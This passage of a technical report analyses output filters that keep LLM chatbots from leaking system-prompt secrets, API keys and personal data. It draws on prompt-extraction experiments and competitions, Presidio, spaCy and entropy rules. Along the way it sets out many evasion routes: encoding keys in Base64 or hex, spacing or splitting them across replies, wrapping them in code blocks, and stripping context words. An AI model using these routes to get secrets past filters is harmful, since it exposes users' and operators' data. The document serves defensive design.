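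Deep and colleagues also ran three models with their normal safety settings and no other defence. All three leaked every secret. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so over 300 rounds. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result may partly reflect a less effective attacker.

Both configurations with an output filter then went through three more runs of 500 rounds, which Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks, and no reply scored above zero. The scorer and the filter looked for the same kind of plain strings, so the score had to be zero whatever the attacker did. The runs therefore mostly confirmed that the code worked. Deep and colleagues also did not test attacks that build up over several messages.

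The scoring also weakened the attacker, which used scores to choose which messages to develop. Every message scored zero against the filter, so the attacker had no successes to build on. Even a message that made the model print the key in Base64 would have been scored as a failure. The attacker could still study the refusals, but it was much less adaptive against the output filter than against the other defences.

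The comparison with and without the filter is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from the full set of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. But each leaked secret would have scored 0.30 and the highest score was 0.10, so there was no complete secret for the filter to catch. Those 23 replies contained the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions.

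Deep and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so it is also unclear how much harmless text the filter blocked. Their paper describes the filter once as blocking any substring of the system prompt and once as checking for the secret values. It probably blocked more than the secret values, because no reply that passed contained even the chatbot's name. A filter like that could easily block a harmless reply in which the chatbot introduces itself.

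The experiment shows that a string comparison keeps working through thousands of attempts, even when a model's own restraint fails. With no defence, the same model revealed every secret by round nine, so it very likely printed the secrets many times behind the output filter too, yet none reached the attacker in plain form. This is strong evidence that exact matching protects secrets printed as they are stored. The SaTML competition provides better evidence about encoded or divided secrets, because its participants were actively looking for those forms.

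### Redaction or blocking

Redaction does less harm than blocking when the filter raises a false alarm, because the customer still gets an answer. But redacting a real secret shows the customer where it was.

Suppose a reply lists all 10,000 four-digit codes, one of which is secret. A filter that redacts exact matches removes only the secret code, so the gap in the list reveals it. A filter that blocks the whole reply reveals only whether the list contained the code, so a user would need about fourteen replies to find it, halving the range each time. Redacting every four-digit number partly solves the problem, but it also removes years and four-digit house numbers.

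Redacting very short pieces is worse still. Debenedetti and colleagues report that some SaTML filters replaced individual characters of the secret wherever they occurred. Attackers asked harmless questions and worked out the secret's characters from which ones were missing in the answers.

The replacement can also reveal information. A row of asterisks as long as the secret reveals its length, so RWX's *Secrets scrubbing*, the manual of another build service, specifies a fixed number. Any visible marker still confirms that the model printed the secret. In their audit, Serpa and colleagues had their test program replace the secret code with a marker in everything it sent back to the attacking agent, so that the agent would learn it had succeeded without seeing the code. A real attacker would learn the same from Tern's filter, and could then ask for the key in another form.

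Blocking hides the position and the surrounding text, but the customer can usually tell that something happened. Team Hestia's filter returned an empty reply, and WreckTheLine's returned the user's own message. Tern would reveal less by sending the same apology customers get when the model is overloaded.

A filter can also combine redaction and blocking. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested such a filter on agents that could disclose sensitive connections between facts from different sessions. A language model reviewed each answer and deleted the offending words, refusing only if nothing useful would remain. Disclosures fell, but refusals on legitimate tasks rose, even though the reviewing model's instructions specified exactly what it could allow. Exact matching on a long key hardly ever raises a false alarm, so Tern loses little by blocking. If only a piece of the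 key matched, the developers should also replace the key, because earlier replies may have contained other pieces.

### Decoy secrets

A decoy is a false secret that developers put beside the real one in the system prompt, in the same format. The filter has to block both, because if it blocked only the real secret, an attacker would know that any value that got through was false. Decoys help when the filter fails, because an attacker who gets an encoded value past it still doesn't know whether the value is real.

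Decoys give little protection if the attacker can test each candidate. WreckTheLine used five decoys, which left six candidates, or at most 2.6 bits of extra uncertainty, and the SaTML rules allowed ten guesses. The decoys also stayed the same across chats, so attackers noticed the repeated wrong answers and told the model to ignore them until it produced something new. Hestia expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt and made that one a decoy, but attackers got past that defence too. Debenedetti and colleagues still think that decoys probably worked better than trying to block every form of the secret, and suggest looking for decoys that are harder to recognise.

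Unlike the competitors, Tern runs the service that accepts the key, so it can program that service to reject decoys and alert the developers whenever someone tries to use one. The attacker then has to risk discovery to find out which key is real, and the developers learn of a leak that the filter missed. But the model needs the real key to look up parcels, and with several keys in its prompt it may sometimes use a decoy by mistake, which would set off the same alert.

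## How do Presidio and spaCy recognise personal data, and what do they miss?

Exact matching protects only the values that Tern can list. Suppose a courier types "left with Rosalind Achterberg at no. 14" into an order's notes, and the chatbot repeats this to anyone who asks about the parcel. Nobody has registered Mrs Achterberg's name with the filter, so the filter has to recognise it as a name. Developers often combine two free tools for this. spaCy is a Python library for analysing text, made by Explosion. Presidio is a toolkit for finding and removing personal data. By default it uses spaCy to find names, and it adds its own rules for telephone numbers, card numbers and similar data.

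Microsoft started Presidio, but the project has recently moved. Microsoft's *presidio-analyzer 2.2.362* describes a release from March 2026, and Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer package* gives Microsoft's GitHub repository as its origin. The repository now belongs to Data Privacy Stack, according to the GitHub profile of omri374, a core contributor and a member of that organisation. The documentation is still on Microsoft's site. Its front page, Microsoft's *Presidio*, warns that the toolkit may miss some sensitive information and that users need other protections as well.

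### How spaCy finds a name

spaCy first splits the text into tokens, which here are words, numbers and punctuation marks. It keeps "Wieland" whole, but it splits a card number with hyphens into four short numbers and three hyphens.

It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers representing it. The vector starts from the token's features, including its lower-case spelling, its first and last letters, and its shape (for example, a capital followed by small letters). A neural network then mixes in information from the neighbouring tokens, so "Rose" gets different vectors in "Rose signed for it" and "Rose Lane is closed".

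Finally, spaCy goes through the tokens from left to right and predicts whether each one begins a labelled stretch, continues it, ends it or lies outside. In "The parcel is with Tomasz Wieland", it should mark "Tomasz" as the beginning of a person's name and "Wieland" as the end. The network learned this from texts that people had labelled by hand. It doesn't look names up in a directory, so it can find names that weren't in those texts, but it can also mistake a street name for a person's name.

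The English spaCy models have 18 labels, including ones for people, organisations, dates, sums of money and works of art, but none for telephone numbers, card numbers or passwords.

### What a bigger model buys

spaCy's *Trained Models & Pipelines* explains how the models differ. The small model builds its vectors from the features above. The large one also has a stored table of about 500,000 word vectors. The transformer model uses the type of network that chatbots use, which can relate words that are far apart.

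| English model | Accuracy (F-score) | Words per second, ordinary processor | Words per second, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.6 | – | – |
| Large | 85.5 | 10,014 | 14,954 |
| Transformer | 89.8 | 684 | 3,768 |

The small model's score comes from its model card, Explosion's *en_core_web_sm*. The other figures come from spaCy's *Facts & Figures*, which compares speed only for the two bigger models. The F-score combines precision and recall into one number. The small model has 84.55% precision and 84.57% recall. All three scores were measured on OntoNotes 5.0, a hand-labelled collection of news, conversations and web text.

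The large model's word table adds only about one point to its score. The transformer closes about 30% of the gap between the large model's score and a perfect score, but it takes about fifteen times as long on an ordinary processor.

At a recall of 85%, spaCy misses about 15 names in 100. If a reply contains three strangers' names and the misses are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one name gets through. The true figure for Tern could be better or worse. The published scores average over all 18 labels, so recall may be higher for people's names than for dates or works of art. The scores also count a name with the wrong boundaries as an error, although a filter that removes "Wieland" and leaves "Tomasz" still gives some protection. On the other hand, the models were trained on OntoNotes, so they probably do better on that collection than on a parcel company's order notes.

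### One sentence through Presidio

Suppose Tern's chatbot is about to send a customer this sentence:

> Tomasz Wieland paid by credit card 4000-1234-5678-9017 and his phone is 212-555-0147.

Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* contains a 2019 log of Presidio's steps for a very similar sentence. Newer versions may start from different scores, but the steps still match the order given in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*.

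Presidio's analyzer first passes the text to a natural language processing (NLP) engine, normally spaCy, which returns the tokens, their dictionary forms and any named entities. The analyzer then runs a set of recognisers, each of which detects one or more types of data. For each finding, a recogniser returns the start and end positions, the type, and a score between 0 and 1.

Presidio's name recogniser uses spaCy's label for Tomasz Wieland and gives it a confidence score of 0.85. spaCy returns its labels without a probability, so every person it finds gets the same score, whether the case is obvious or doubtful.

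The card and telephone recognisers use regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. The card pattern in the log accepts 13 to 17 digits in four groups, with an optional hyphen or space between groups. Many harmless numbers fit this pattern, so a match starts with a score of only 0.3. The telephone pattern accepts three digits, a separator, three more digits and then four, and a match starts with a score of 0.5.

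Presidio can test a card number further with the Luhn algorithm, because the last digit of a card number is a checksum. The algorithm doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and then adds everything up.

| Digit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
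| Counts as | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The total is 60. A valid number gives a multiple of ten, so this one passes and Presidio raises its score to 1.0. If the total had been 61, Presidio would have set the score to 0 and dropped the finding.

Only one random number in ten passes the checksum, so using it removes about 90% of the false alarms from order numbers that look like card numbers. But changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail, and Presidio then discards the match. If a reply gives the card number with one digit changed and explains the change, the customer can still recover the number. The near matching described earlier would catch this if the filter already had the number.

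Presidio next looks for context words, which are words that often appear near a particular type of data. A context word adds 0.35 by default, so "phone" takes the telephone number from 0.5 to 0.85. Presidio also raises any finding with a context word to at least 0.4. In an example from Microsoft, the five-digit number in "My zip code is 90210" would score 0.01 by itself and scores 0.4 with its context. The card number is already at the maximum. (The 2019 log attributes the card's rise to the word "credit", but in the current code the checksum alone is enough.)

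| Finding | First score | After the checksum | After context words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasz Wieland | 0.85 | no checksum | 0.85 |
| 4000-1234-5678-9017 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 212-555-0147 | 0.5 | no checksum | 0.85 |

According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the standard version recognises only single context words, such as "phone". A developer who wanted to use a phrase such as "sort code" would have to write an extension.

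### Choosing a threshold

The analyzer then drops every finding that scores below a threshold. Presidio's default is 0, so it keeps even the lowest-scoring findings. Some products built on Presidio use higher thresholds. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, uses 0.2, and Haystack, deepset's framework for building applications on language models, uses 0.35.

At a threshold of 0, the filter may flag any five-digit number as a zip code, including Tern's depot numbers. At 0.6, the value in one of NVIDIA's sample configurations, those false alarms disappear. But the filter then also misses a real telephone number if the reply contains only "212-555-0147", because without the word "phone" the number scores 0.5. A user who notices that Tern's chatbot blanks out telephone numbers could get one by asking the model to reply with only the number.

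Context words therefore work well for catching accidental leaks, where the model writes an ordinary sentence around the number, but they work poorly against someone who controls the wording. Tern should set the threshold for telephone numbers below the score a number gets from the pattern alone, and accept more false alarms.

### Overlaps and replacements

Two recognisers may mark the same text. The analyzer removes a finding only if another finding of the same type covers it, and leaves other overlaps to a second component, the anonymizer. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* describes how this component handles them. If two findings cover the same characters, the anonymizer keeps the one with the higher score. If one lies inside the other, it keeps the longer one, even if its score is lower. If they overlap only partly, it replaces both, so "I'm George Washington Square Park" becomes "I'm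 <PERSON><LOCATION>".

Choosing the longer finding is cautious as long as the anonymizer removes it. But the anonymizer's "keep" operation leaves a finding in place. If Tern keeps locations and spaCy labels "Wieland House, 212-555-0147" as one long location, the telephone number could stay in the reply.

For everything else, developers choose how to hide the finding:

- *Replace* puts the type in place of the value, as in <PHONE_NUMBER>. This is the default.
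- *Redact* deletes the value.
- *Mask* overwrites a chosen number of characters. In one of Microsoft's examples, it covers the last four digits of a nine-digit telephone number, which leaves only 10,000 candidates.
- *Hash* replaces the value with a code computed from it. With a plain hash, someone could try all ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers in about a second at the speed assumed earlier for hashed secrets.
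- *Encrypt* lets anyone with the key restore the value.

Replacement is the best choice for an output filter, because a customer reading a chat has no use for hashed or encrypted values. Tern's customer would see "<PERSON> paid by credit card <CREDIT_CARD> and his phone is <PHONE_NUMBER>." Hashing and encryption make sense for stored records, where an analyst may need to tell that two entries concern the same person.

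### A test on 17,000 texts

Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, tested Presidio on 16 types of personally identifiable information (PII) from several countries, including tax numbers, passport numbers and vehicle registrations. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write short texts around each item. Some texts named the type of data ("Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011"), while others left it out ("Order was delivered to 209011").

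They also tested two free models, Piiranha and Starpii, which developers had downloaded more than 300,000 and 580,000 times respectively. Starpii was trained to find personal data in program code, so ordinary sentences were an unfair test for it. The table gives the share of texts in which each tool found no personal data, first for texts that named the type of data and then for texts that did not.

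| Kind of text | Presidio | Piiranha | Starpii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% / 12% | 22% / 39% | 54% / 91% |
| Ambiguous | 9% / 21% | 35% / 56% | 71% / 98% |
| Typing errors and clutter | 1% / 3% | 7% / 12% | 26% / 56% |
| More than one language | 0.9% / 1% | 21% / 39% | 36% / 79% |
| Deliberately misleading | 4% / 7% | 19% / 24% | 69% / 81% |

Presidio's results look impressive here partly because the measure is lenient. Most texts contained several pieces of personal data, and a tool avoided a miss if it found any one of them. A tool that found the town but overlooked the passport number did as well as one that found both. Cluttered texts probably appear easier than plain ones because they gave the tools more things to find.

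Presidio has a low miss rate, but it often mislabels what it finds. Singh and Narayanan used default thresholds, and Presidio's default keeps every low-confidence match. When Presidio found the item under test, it assigned the wrong type in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the kind of text. Piiranha's rate was between 30% and 52% in all but one condition. The tools labelled card numbers as dates, places and people, and bank accounts as passports and telephone numbers. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because a tool can't give the right label if that label isn't on its list. For instance, an Indian UPI payment address contains an @ sign, and the tools often labelled it as an email address.

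A wrong label matters when a filter treats types of data differently, but not when it removes everything it finds. If Tern removes card numbers and lets dates through, a card number labelled as a date reaches the customer.

Presidio did worst on card numbers, finding nothing in 18% of those texts, compared with 7% for personal names and 1% for passport numbers. Its card recogniser is a fixed rule with no training data, so Singh and Narayanan's suggestion that training data lacked variety does not explain the misses. They also point out that card numbers can have from 12 to 19 digits, which is a problem for Presidio because the pattern in the 2019 log allows only 13 to 17. The pattern also excludes cards that begin with 2, which include some Mastercards. Another explanation is that a language model invented many of the test numbers. If it did not calculate the last digit, about nine in ten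 would fail the Luhn test, and Presidio would be right to ignore them. The 18% may therefore overstate how many real cards Presidio misses.

The test gives neither precision nor recall in the usual sense. Every text contained personal data, so the results can't show how often the tools flag harmless text. Tern's developers would need that figure most, because most of Tern's replies contain no stranger's data. They would have to measure it on Tern's own replies.

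### Where the misses come from

**Names that are also words.** "Grace Field" is probably a woman in "Leave it with Grace Field" and probably a sports ground in "Leave it at Grace Field". Only the preposition shows which label is right, and chatbots often leave such words out of lists and headings. This may explain why Presidio found nothing in 21% of ambiguous texts that did not name the type of data, compared with 12% of plain ones.

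**Other languages.** Presidio needs the language of a text to choose its recognisers. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, the manual for a gateway that connects applications to language models, gives English as the default, which a developer or an individual request can override. If a customer has Tern's chatbot answer in Polish, the reply might say "Paczka czeka u Tomasza Wielanda" (the parcel is waiting at Tomasz Wieland's). An English model was trained on few sentences like this and may miss the name. An exact search for "Tomasz Wieland" wouldn't find it either, because of the Polish endings. Tern should detect the language of each reply rather than rely on a fixed setting, and block replies in languages for which it has no recognisers.

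Languages such as Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so capitalisation can't help a filter recognise names. Presidio had a miss rate of only 1% on multilingual texts, but it may have overlooked names in more of them. Patterns for digits work in most languages, and a text with an overlooked name would still have counted as a success if Presidio found one telephone number in it.

**Lower case and tables.** spaCy's English models learn that a capital in the middle of a sentence often begins a name. When the language model writes "tomasz wieland", that clue is missing and spaCy has to rely on the neighbouring words. In a table row such as "wieland | 212-555-0147 | leeds", the neighbours are other data. The row also lacks the context word "phone", which is in the column heading.

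Presidio has a partial solution for structured data. If Tern's application passes it a record as pairs of field names and values, Presidio uses each field name as a context word for its value. This works well for checking the order record before the model receives it, but it doesn't help with a table the model has already written into its reply unless the filter first identifies the columns.

A telephone pattern needs digits, so it misses numbers written in words, such as "two one two, five five five". In a tutorial, Microsoft uses a digit pattern to find 510 in a street address, then adds a separate rule for numbers in words. Presidio also misses card numbers written in words, because it runs the Luhn test only after a digit pattern has matched. That pattern allows separators only between groups of digits, so it also misses a card number with a space after every digit.

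Some filters divide a long reply into chunks and check each separately, so they can miss a name that is split between two chunks. "Tomasz Wieland" has 14 characters, so a cut could split it in 13 places. With 200-character chunks, this happens about 6.5% of the time. LiteLLM starts dividing text only at around 500,000 bytes, where the risk for a name this long is about 1 in 38,000. It also overlaps the chunks, so that text near a cut appears in both. An overlap of 13 characters keeps this name whole in at least one chunk, but the overlap should be much longer because spaCy also needs the words around the name, and a telephone number's score drops by 0.35 if "phone" ends up in the previous chunk.

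### Encoded names, divided names and API keys

Base64 encoding replaces the two capitalised words "Tomasz Wieland" with "VG9tYXN6IFdpZWxhbmQ=", a token that was not in spaCy's training data. If the reply says "The sender is VG9tYXN6IFdpZWxhbmQ=", the first three words still suggest that a name will follow, and spaCy may label the string as a person by luck. If the reply contains only the string, nothing suggests a name. Writing a name backwards or putting a space after every letter causes the same problem. Capitalisation, spelling and sentence context help NER with ordinary text, and most encodings remove at least two of them.

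Splitting a name across replies interferes less with recognition when the split falls between words. "His first name is Tomasz" and "His surname is Wieland" are ordinary sentences, and spaCy has a fair chance of labelling the name in each. The name is harder to recognise when a reply contains only the word "Wieland", and harder still when it is split into "Wie" and "land", because "land" is a common English word. Joining the replies before running spaCy would restore the spelling but would not produce a natural sentence.

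NER is a poor choice for detecting API keys, even when they are not encoded or divided. Each key is a random string, so the characters of keys in a training set don't help a model predict those of a new one. Keys from one service share a fixed format, which a structural rule can describe exactly and an NER model could at best approximate. The surrounding text isn't much help either, since keys often appear in code or by themselves. spaCy's standard models also have no label for API keys, and might label one as a product or an organisation.

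### Is NER too noisy for an output filter?

Equalify, a project at the University of Illinois Chicago, uses Presidio to check course materials. Its programmers switched off the recognisers for people, places and dates because these often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for personal data. They kept the patterns for email addresses, card numbers and similar items, and set the confidence threshold at 0.85.

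Tern would have the same problem if it blocked every reply with a suspected name. Suppose a typical reply contains five capitalised phrases that aren't people, such as streets, depots and products, and spaCy mistakes each for a person 2% of the time. Tern's help desk would then block about 10% of harmless replies, which would probably drive customers away.

The usual answer is to set a different threshold and a different action for each type of data. LiteLLM lets developers do both. Tern could block a reply with a card number that scores at least 0.8, and replace a suspected name with <PERSON> without blocking anything else. In the example above, 10% of replies would then lose a phrase while the rest of the answer survived. (LiteLLM's standard error message names the type of data it found, so Tern should replace it with the same general apology as for other blocked replies.)

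Redaction doesn't help with missed names, though, and thresholds help less than they seem to. Every person spaCy finds scores 0.85, so a threshold above 0.85 drops all of them and any other threshold keeps them all. To remove only the likely names, Tern would need to replace spaCy with a model that gives each finding its own probability. Presidio supports such models, but they are slower. Setting separate actions or thresholds for each type of data also depends on correct labels, which Presidio often failed to give in Singh and Narayanan's test. Tern would need to check that Presidio labels its own data correctly before relying on these settings.

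Tern can gain more by giving Presidio information the application already has. Presidio accepts an allow list of words to leave alone. If the application adds the customer's own name and address to it for each request, "The driver will ask for Ines Okafor" goes through unchanged. Presidio compares a whole finding with each entry, so "Ines Okafor" on the list does not cover "Okafor" by itself, and the list has to include the forms the chatbot uses.

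Presidio also accepts extra recognisers for a single request, including a deny list of words to remove. Tern's application can put the names from the order record in that list, with "Tomasz", "Wieland" and the full name as separate entries. spaCy then only has to find names that no field in the record contains, such as Mrs Achterberg's in the courier's note. It will miss some of those, so the safest course is to keep such notes out of the model's input unless the customer's question requires them.

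## How can an API key be recognised without knowing its value?

A courier's note can also contain an API key that nobody has registered. Exact matching and NER will probably both miss it. With structural matching, the filter looks for the format that an issuer gives all its keys, or for strings that look too random to be ordinary text.

Both methods come from scanners that search source code for keys left there by mistake, and many chatbot filters reuse those scanners. Bifrost's *Secrets Detection* describes a gateway that checks requests and replies with the default rules of Gitleaks, a popular code scanner. A validator from Guardrails AI does the same job with the detect-secrets library.

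### GitHub's token format

Until 2021, many of GitHub's access tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, labels every saved change with a hash of exactly the same form, so no scanner could tell a stray token from a harmless label. GitHub (2021) explains in *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats* how its engineers fixed this. A personal access token still had 40 characters, but they now came in three parts:

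| Part | Characters | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 4 | ghp_ |
| Random part | 30 | letters and digits |
| Checksum | 6 | calculated from the random part |

The prefix combines "gh" for GitHub, a letter for the type of token, and an underscore. Standard Base64 has no underscore, so data encoded in it can't contain the prefix by accident. The Base64 variant used in web addresses does include underscores, but a given run of four characters turns up in it only about once in 17 million positions. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce its scanner's false-positive rate to 0.5%.

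The checksum removes nearly all the rest. GitHub uses CRC32, a standard algorithm that treats the characters as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed value and keeps the 32-bit remainder. GitHub writes the remainder using the 62 upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits. This takes six characters, because five can represent only 916 million of the 4.3 billion possible values. To check a candidate, a scanner repeats the calculation and compares the result with the last six characters.

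For any given random part, only one of the 62⁶ (about 57 billion) possible checksums is correct, so a scanner that verifies the checksum will reject almost every string that has the right prefix and length but a random ending. It will also reject placeholders such as "ghp_" followed by a row of x's. The checksum doesn't show whether a token still works, and anyone can calculate a correct one for an invented token, but people who write examples for a manual seldom do.

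A chatbot filter should use the checksum differently from a code scanner. Changing one character of a real token makes it fail the checksum, as it makes a card number fail the Luhn test, but the reader can easily change the character back. Tern's filter should therefore withhold anything with the right prefix and about the right length, and use the checksum only to decide whether to alert the developers.

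GitHub recommends the same design to other companies that issue tokens, and it adopted it for npm, its service for sharing JavaScript code. According to GitHub's *Announcing npm's new access token format*, npm's tokens were previously UUIDs, a 36-character format that software uses for all kinds of identifiers. Tern issues its own keys, so it could add a six-character checksum to each new one.

### When the format changes

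A format rule works only as long as the issuer keeps the format. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a new format for the "ghs_" tokens it issues to installed applications. They would grow from 40 characters to about 520, and the prefix would be followed by the application's number, an underscore and a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed block of data in three parts separated by dots. GitHub warned developers about patterns such as `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`, which matches "ghs_" followed by 36 letters or digits. This pattern misses the new tokens because their second underscore comes only a few characters after the prefix.

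GitHub was mainly concerned about applications that would reject valid tokens, a failure their developers would soon notice. A filter with the same pattern lets every new token through without an error, and its alarm count falls slightly, which looks like an improvement. A looser rule, such as "ghs_" followed by at least 20 characters of any kind used in tokens, would still have matched the new tokens. In a later notice, GitHub (2026) describes a request header that makes it issue a token in the new format. Developers can use this header to test their filters as well as their applications.

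### Prefix lists and nearby words

*Secret Keys*, a page in the manual for the workflow automation tool ByteChef, lists the rules of a typical chatbot filter. They include "AKIA" plus 16 characters for Amazon's access keys, "AIza" plus 35 for Google's, and "ghp_" plus 36 for GitHub's. A broader rule flags any unbroken run of characters that starts with one of 14 prefixes, whatever its length. This catches the first half of a divided GitHub key, but not the second half, which has no prefix. The prefixes also include "key-", "api-" and "token-", so as documented the rule would flag "key-value" and "token-based", which are common in conversations about programming.

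Some keys have no prefix. Amazon's secret keys, for example, are just 40 characters, so ByteChef flags one only if it is in quotation marks and the word "aws" appears shortly before it. SecretSifter, a scanner for web traffic described below, has 134 rules that depend on format alone and 52 that also require the issuer's name nearby. ByteChef's strictest setting flags any value of 16 or more characters after a label such as "password=" or "api_key=", but ByteChef warns that this causes many false alarms if the text contains sample configuration files.

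Nearby words are useful for recognising keys in configuration files, where programmers nearly always label them. In a chat, they are as unreliable as Presidio's context words, because a user can ask the model to output the key without a label.

ByteChef's list doesn't include the prefix of Tern's own API keys. Tern's developers can write a one-line rule for it, but if they forget, only a test for randomness can detect the key.

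### Measuring randomness

Entropy measures, in bits per character, how evenly a string uses its characters. If character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the string, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Take "Undeliverable", a word Tern's chatbot might well use. It has 13 characters. The letter e fills three places, l fills two, and eight other characters fill one each, so

$$H = \frac{3}{13}\log_2\frac{13}{3} + \frac{2}{13}\log_2\frac{13}{2} + 8\times\frac{1}{13}\log_2 13 \approx 3.18.$$

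A string of one repeated character has an entropy of zero. The leak detector in Dart, a programming language from Google, calculates entropy in about a dozen lines of code.

| String | Characters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Undeliverable | 13 | 3.18 |
| 7c03a7e1c95f073aec25f3e9a1c0748b (an invented hexadecimal key) | 32 | 3.66 |
| tern_Q7mVx2LcR9tZk4HwB8sNf3Yd | 29 | 4.79 |

The word correctly scores lowest, but only slightly below the hexadecimal key. Entropy is also only a rough sign of randomness, because the formula uses how often each character appears, not the order of the characters. The string "abcdefghijklmnop" scores 4.0, more than the hexadecimal key, although its sequence is easy to predict.

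GitHub uses "entropy" in another sense when it reports that its new tokens raised entropy from 160 bits to 178. The 178 bits are the logarithm of the number of possible tokens, or almost six bits for each of the 30 random characters. A scanner has only a single token to work from, so it can measure only how often each character occurs in that token. For a random string of 24 letters and digits, this measurement averages about 4.2 bits per character.

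The shortness of the string also puts a limit on the score. If character *i* occurs *cᵢ* times in a string of *n* characters, then *pᵢ* = *cᵢ*/*n*, and the formula becomes

$$H = \log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i \log_2 c_i.$$

Each distinct character in a string of *n* characters makes up at least 1/*n* of it, so the string's entropy can't exceed log₂ *n*. It reaches that limit only if no character repeats. The entropy also can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the size of the character set, which is 4 bits for hexadecimal.

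### Three published thresholds

ByteChef's randomness test has three settings. The filter flags a string only if it passes every test for the chosen setting. The character classes are lower-case letters, capitals, digits and symbols.

| Setting | Minimum length | Minimum entropy | Minimum character classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Balanced (default) | 10 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Permissive | 30 | 4.0 | 2 |

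The balanced setting's minimum length of 10 characters has no effect, because only longer strings can reach the required 3.8 bits. A 10-character string can score at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a 13-character string at most 3.70. The shortest string that can pass has 14 characters, all different. About one in five random 14-character keys passes, as do about two in five random 16-character keys. A developer who relies on the stated minimum could wrongly assume that the filter covers a 12-character password.

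The ceiling also matters for divided keys. When the model splits Tern's key in two, as in the earlier example, the first half with its prefix has 17 characters and scores 3.97 bits, so the balanced setting flags it. The second half, k4HwB8sNf3Yd, has 12 characters and scores 3.58 bits, the maximum for that length. Unless the filter joins the pieces before testing them, this half passes, as would any piece of 13 characters or fewer.

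A lower-case hexadecimal key gets past two of the three settings. It contains only two classes of character, so the balanced setting never flags it. The permissive setting accepts two classes but requires 4.0 bits, which is the maximum for hexadecimal. A key of 32 digits reaches that maximum only if each of the 16 digits occurs exactly twice, which happens in about one random key in 85 million. A key of 40 digits can never reach it, because 40 is not a multiple of 16. The permissive setting therefore correctly ignores the hashes that Git uses as labels, but it would also miss GitHub's old tokens.

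Only the strict setting flags hexadecimal keys, but it also flags "Undeliverable" at the start of a sentence. The word is long enough, its entropy is above 3.0, and its capital letter gives it a second character class, without which the setting would not flag it.

Tern's own key is one character too short to be caught at the permissive setting. This setting also skips whole categories of key, though its name probably leads some developers to expect that it checks for the same keys with fewer false alarms.

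Another workflow tool, n8n, has a secret-key check with settings of the same three names, but its manual gives no thresholds. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for its library of chatbot checks, lists built-in checks for content safety, data protection and content quality, but mentions none for secret keys, and neither does the longer list for the Python version. These overviews may leave checks out, so a developer who uses any of these products should send a few invented keys through it and count how many come back.

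### Encodings and broken keys

The entropy formula depends only on how many times each character appears, so a key's score stays the same if the key is written backwards or if each letter is replaced with another according to a fixed scheme. A rule based on the prefix would miss both forms. The next table applies ByteChef's three settings to Tern's key in several forms.

| Form of the key | Longest unbroken run | Entropy | Strict | Balanced | Permissive |
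|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | 29 | 4.79 | flagged | flagged | missed |
| Backwards, or with letters replaced | 29 | 4.79 | flagged | flagged | missed |
| Base64 | 39 | 4.80 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Hexadecimal | 58 | 3.42 | flagged | missed | missed |
| A hyphen between characters | 57 | 3.44 | flagged | missed | missed |
| A space between characters | 1 | 0 | missed | missed | missed |

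Base64 makes the key a third longer and keeps its mix of uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits, so the permissive setting catches the encoded key even though it misses the original. An entropy rule can therefore stop an encoded secret without decoding it, which is an advantage over exact matching.

Encodings with a small character set lower the entropy score, which can be at most 4 bits per character for hexadecimal, 3.32 for decimal codes and 1 for binary. Spelling the key out in words turns it into ordinary English, which an entropy rule will probably ignore. Entropy also does little to detect transformed names, addresses and PINs, because most are too short or too regular even before they are transformed.

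The last row of the table fails because of the way the filter divides text. ByteChef treats any run of letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and dots as one token and tests each token separately. A space ends the token, and so does a slash or a plus sign. But standard Base64 uses both of those symbols, and so do many keys. Take this invented one:

> hT4vQz8LmW2kD/Rb7XsJ3dNy9C+fG5pVa6KuE1tM

The whole string has 40 characters, all different, and scores 5.3 bits. But the filter tests only three pieces of it, with 13, 12 and 13 characters, and none of them can reach 3.8 bits. Nobody has attacked the filter here, and the model has printed the key exactly as stored. About 72% of random 40-character keys drawn from the Base64 character set contain at least one slash or plus sign, though many of them still leave one piece long enough to flag.

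ByteChef's manual mentions this limitation. Adding the two symbols to the permitted characters would fix it, but file paths and web addresses would then become long tokens with high scores. It would be better to test the text with and without the two symbols permitted, and to treat the longer tokens as possible keys only if they contain no recognisable words.

Exemptions cause similar problems. To reduce false alarms, ByteChef's randomness test at the balanced and permissive settings skips parts of web addresses and anything that ends like a file name, such as "report.pdf". Developers can also exempt code blocks in chosen programming languages. This makes sense for messages from users, who paste code to get help with it. But a user can also ask the model to put a key in a code block or add ".pdf" to the end, so that an exemption applies to the reply. An output filter should therefore not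 exempt text based only on how it is formatted. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, has a more careful rule. It doesn't count a path in a web address as a secret just because the path looks random, but it still checks the path for known key formats.

### How scanners perform on text that servers send out

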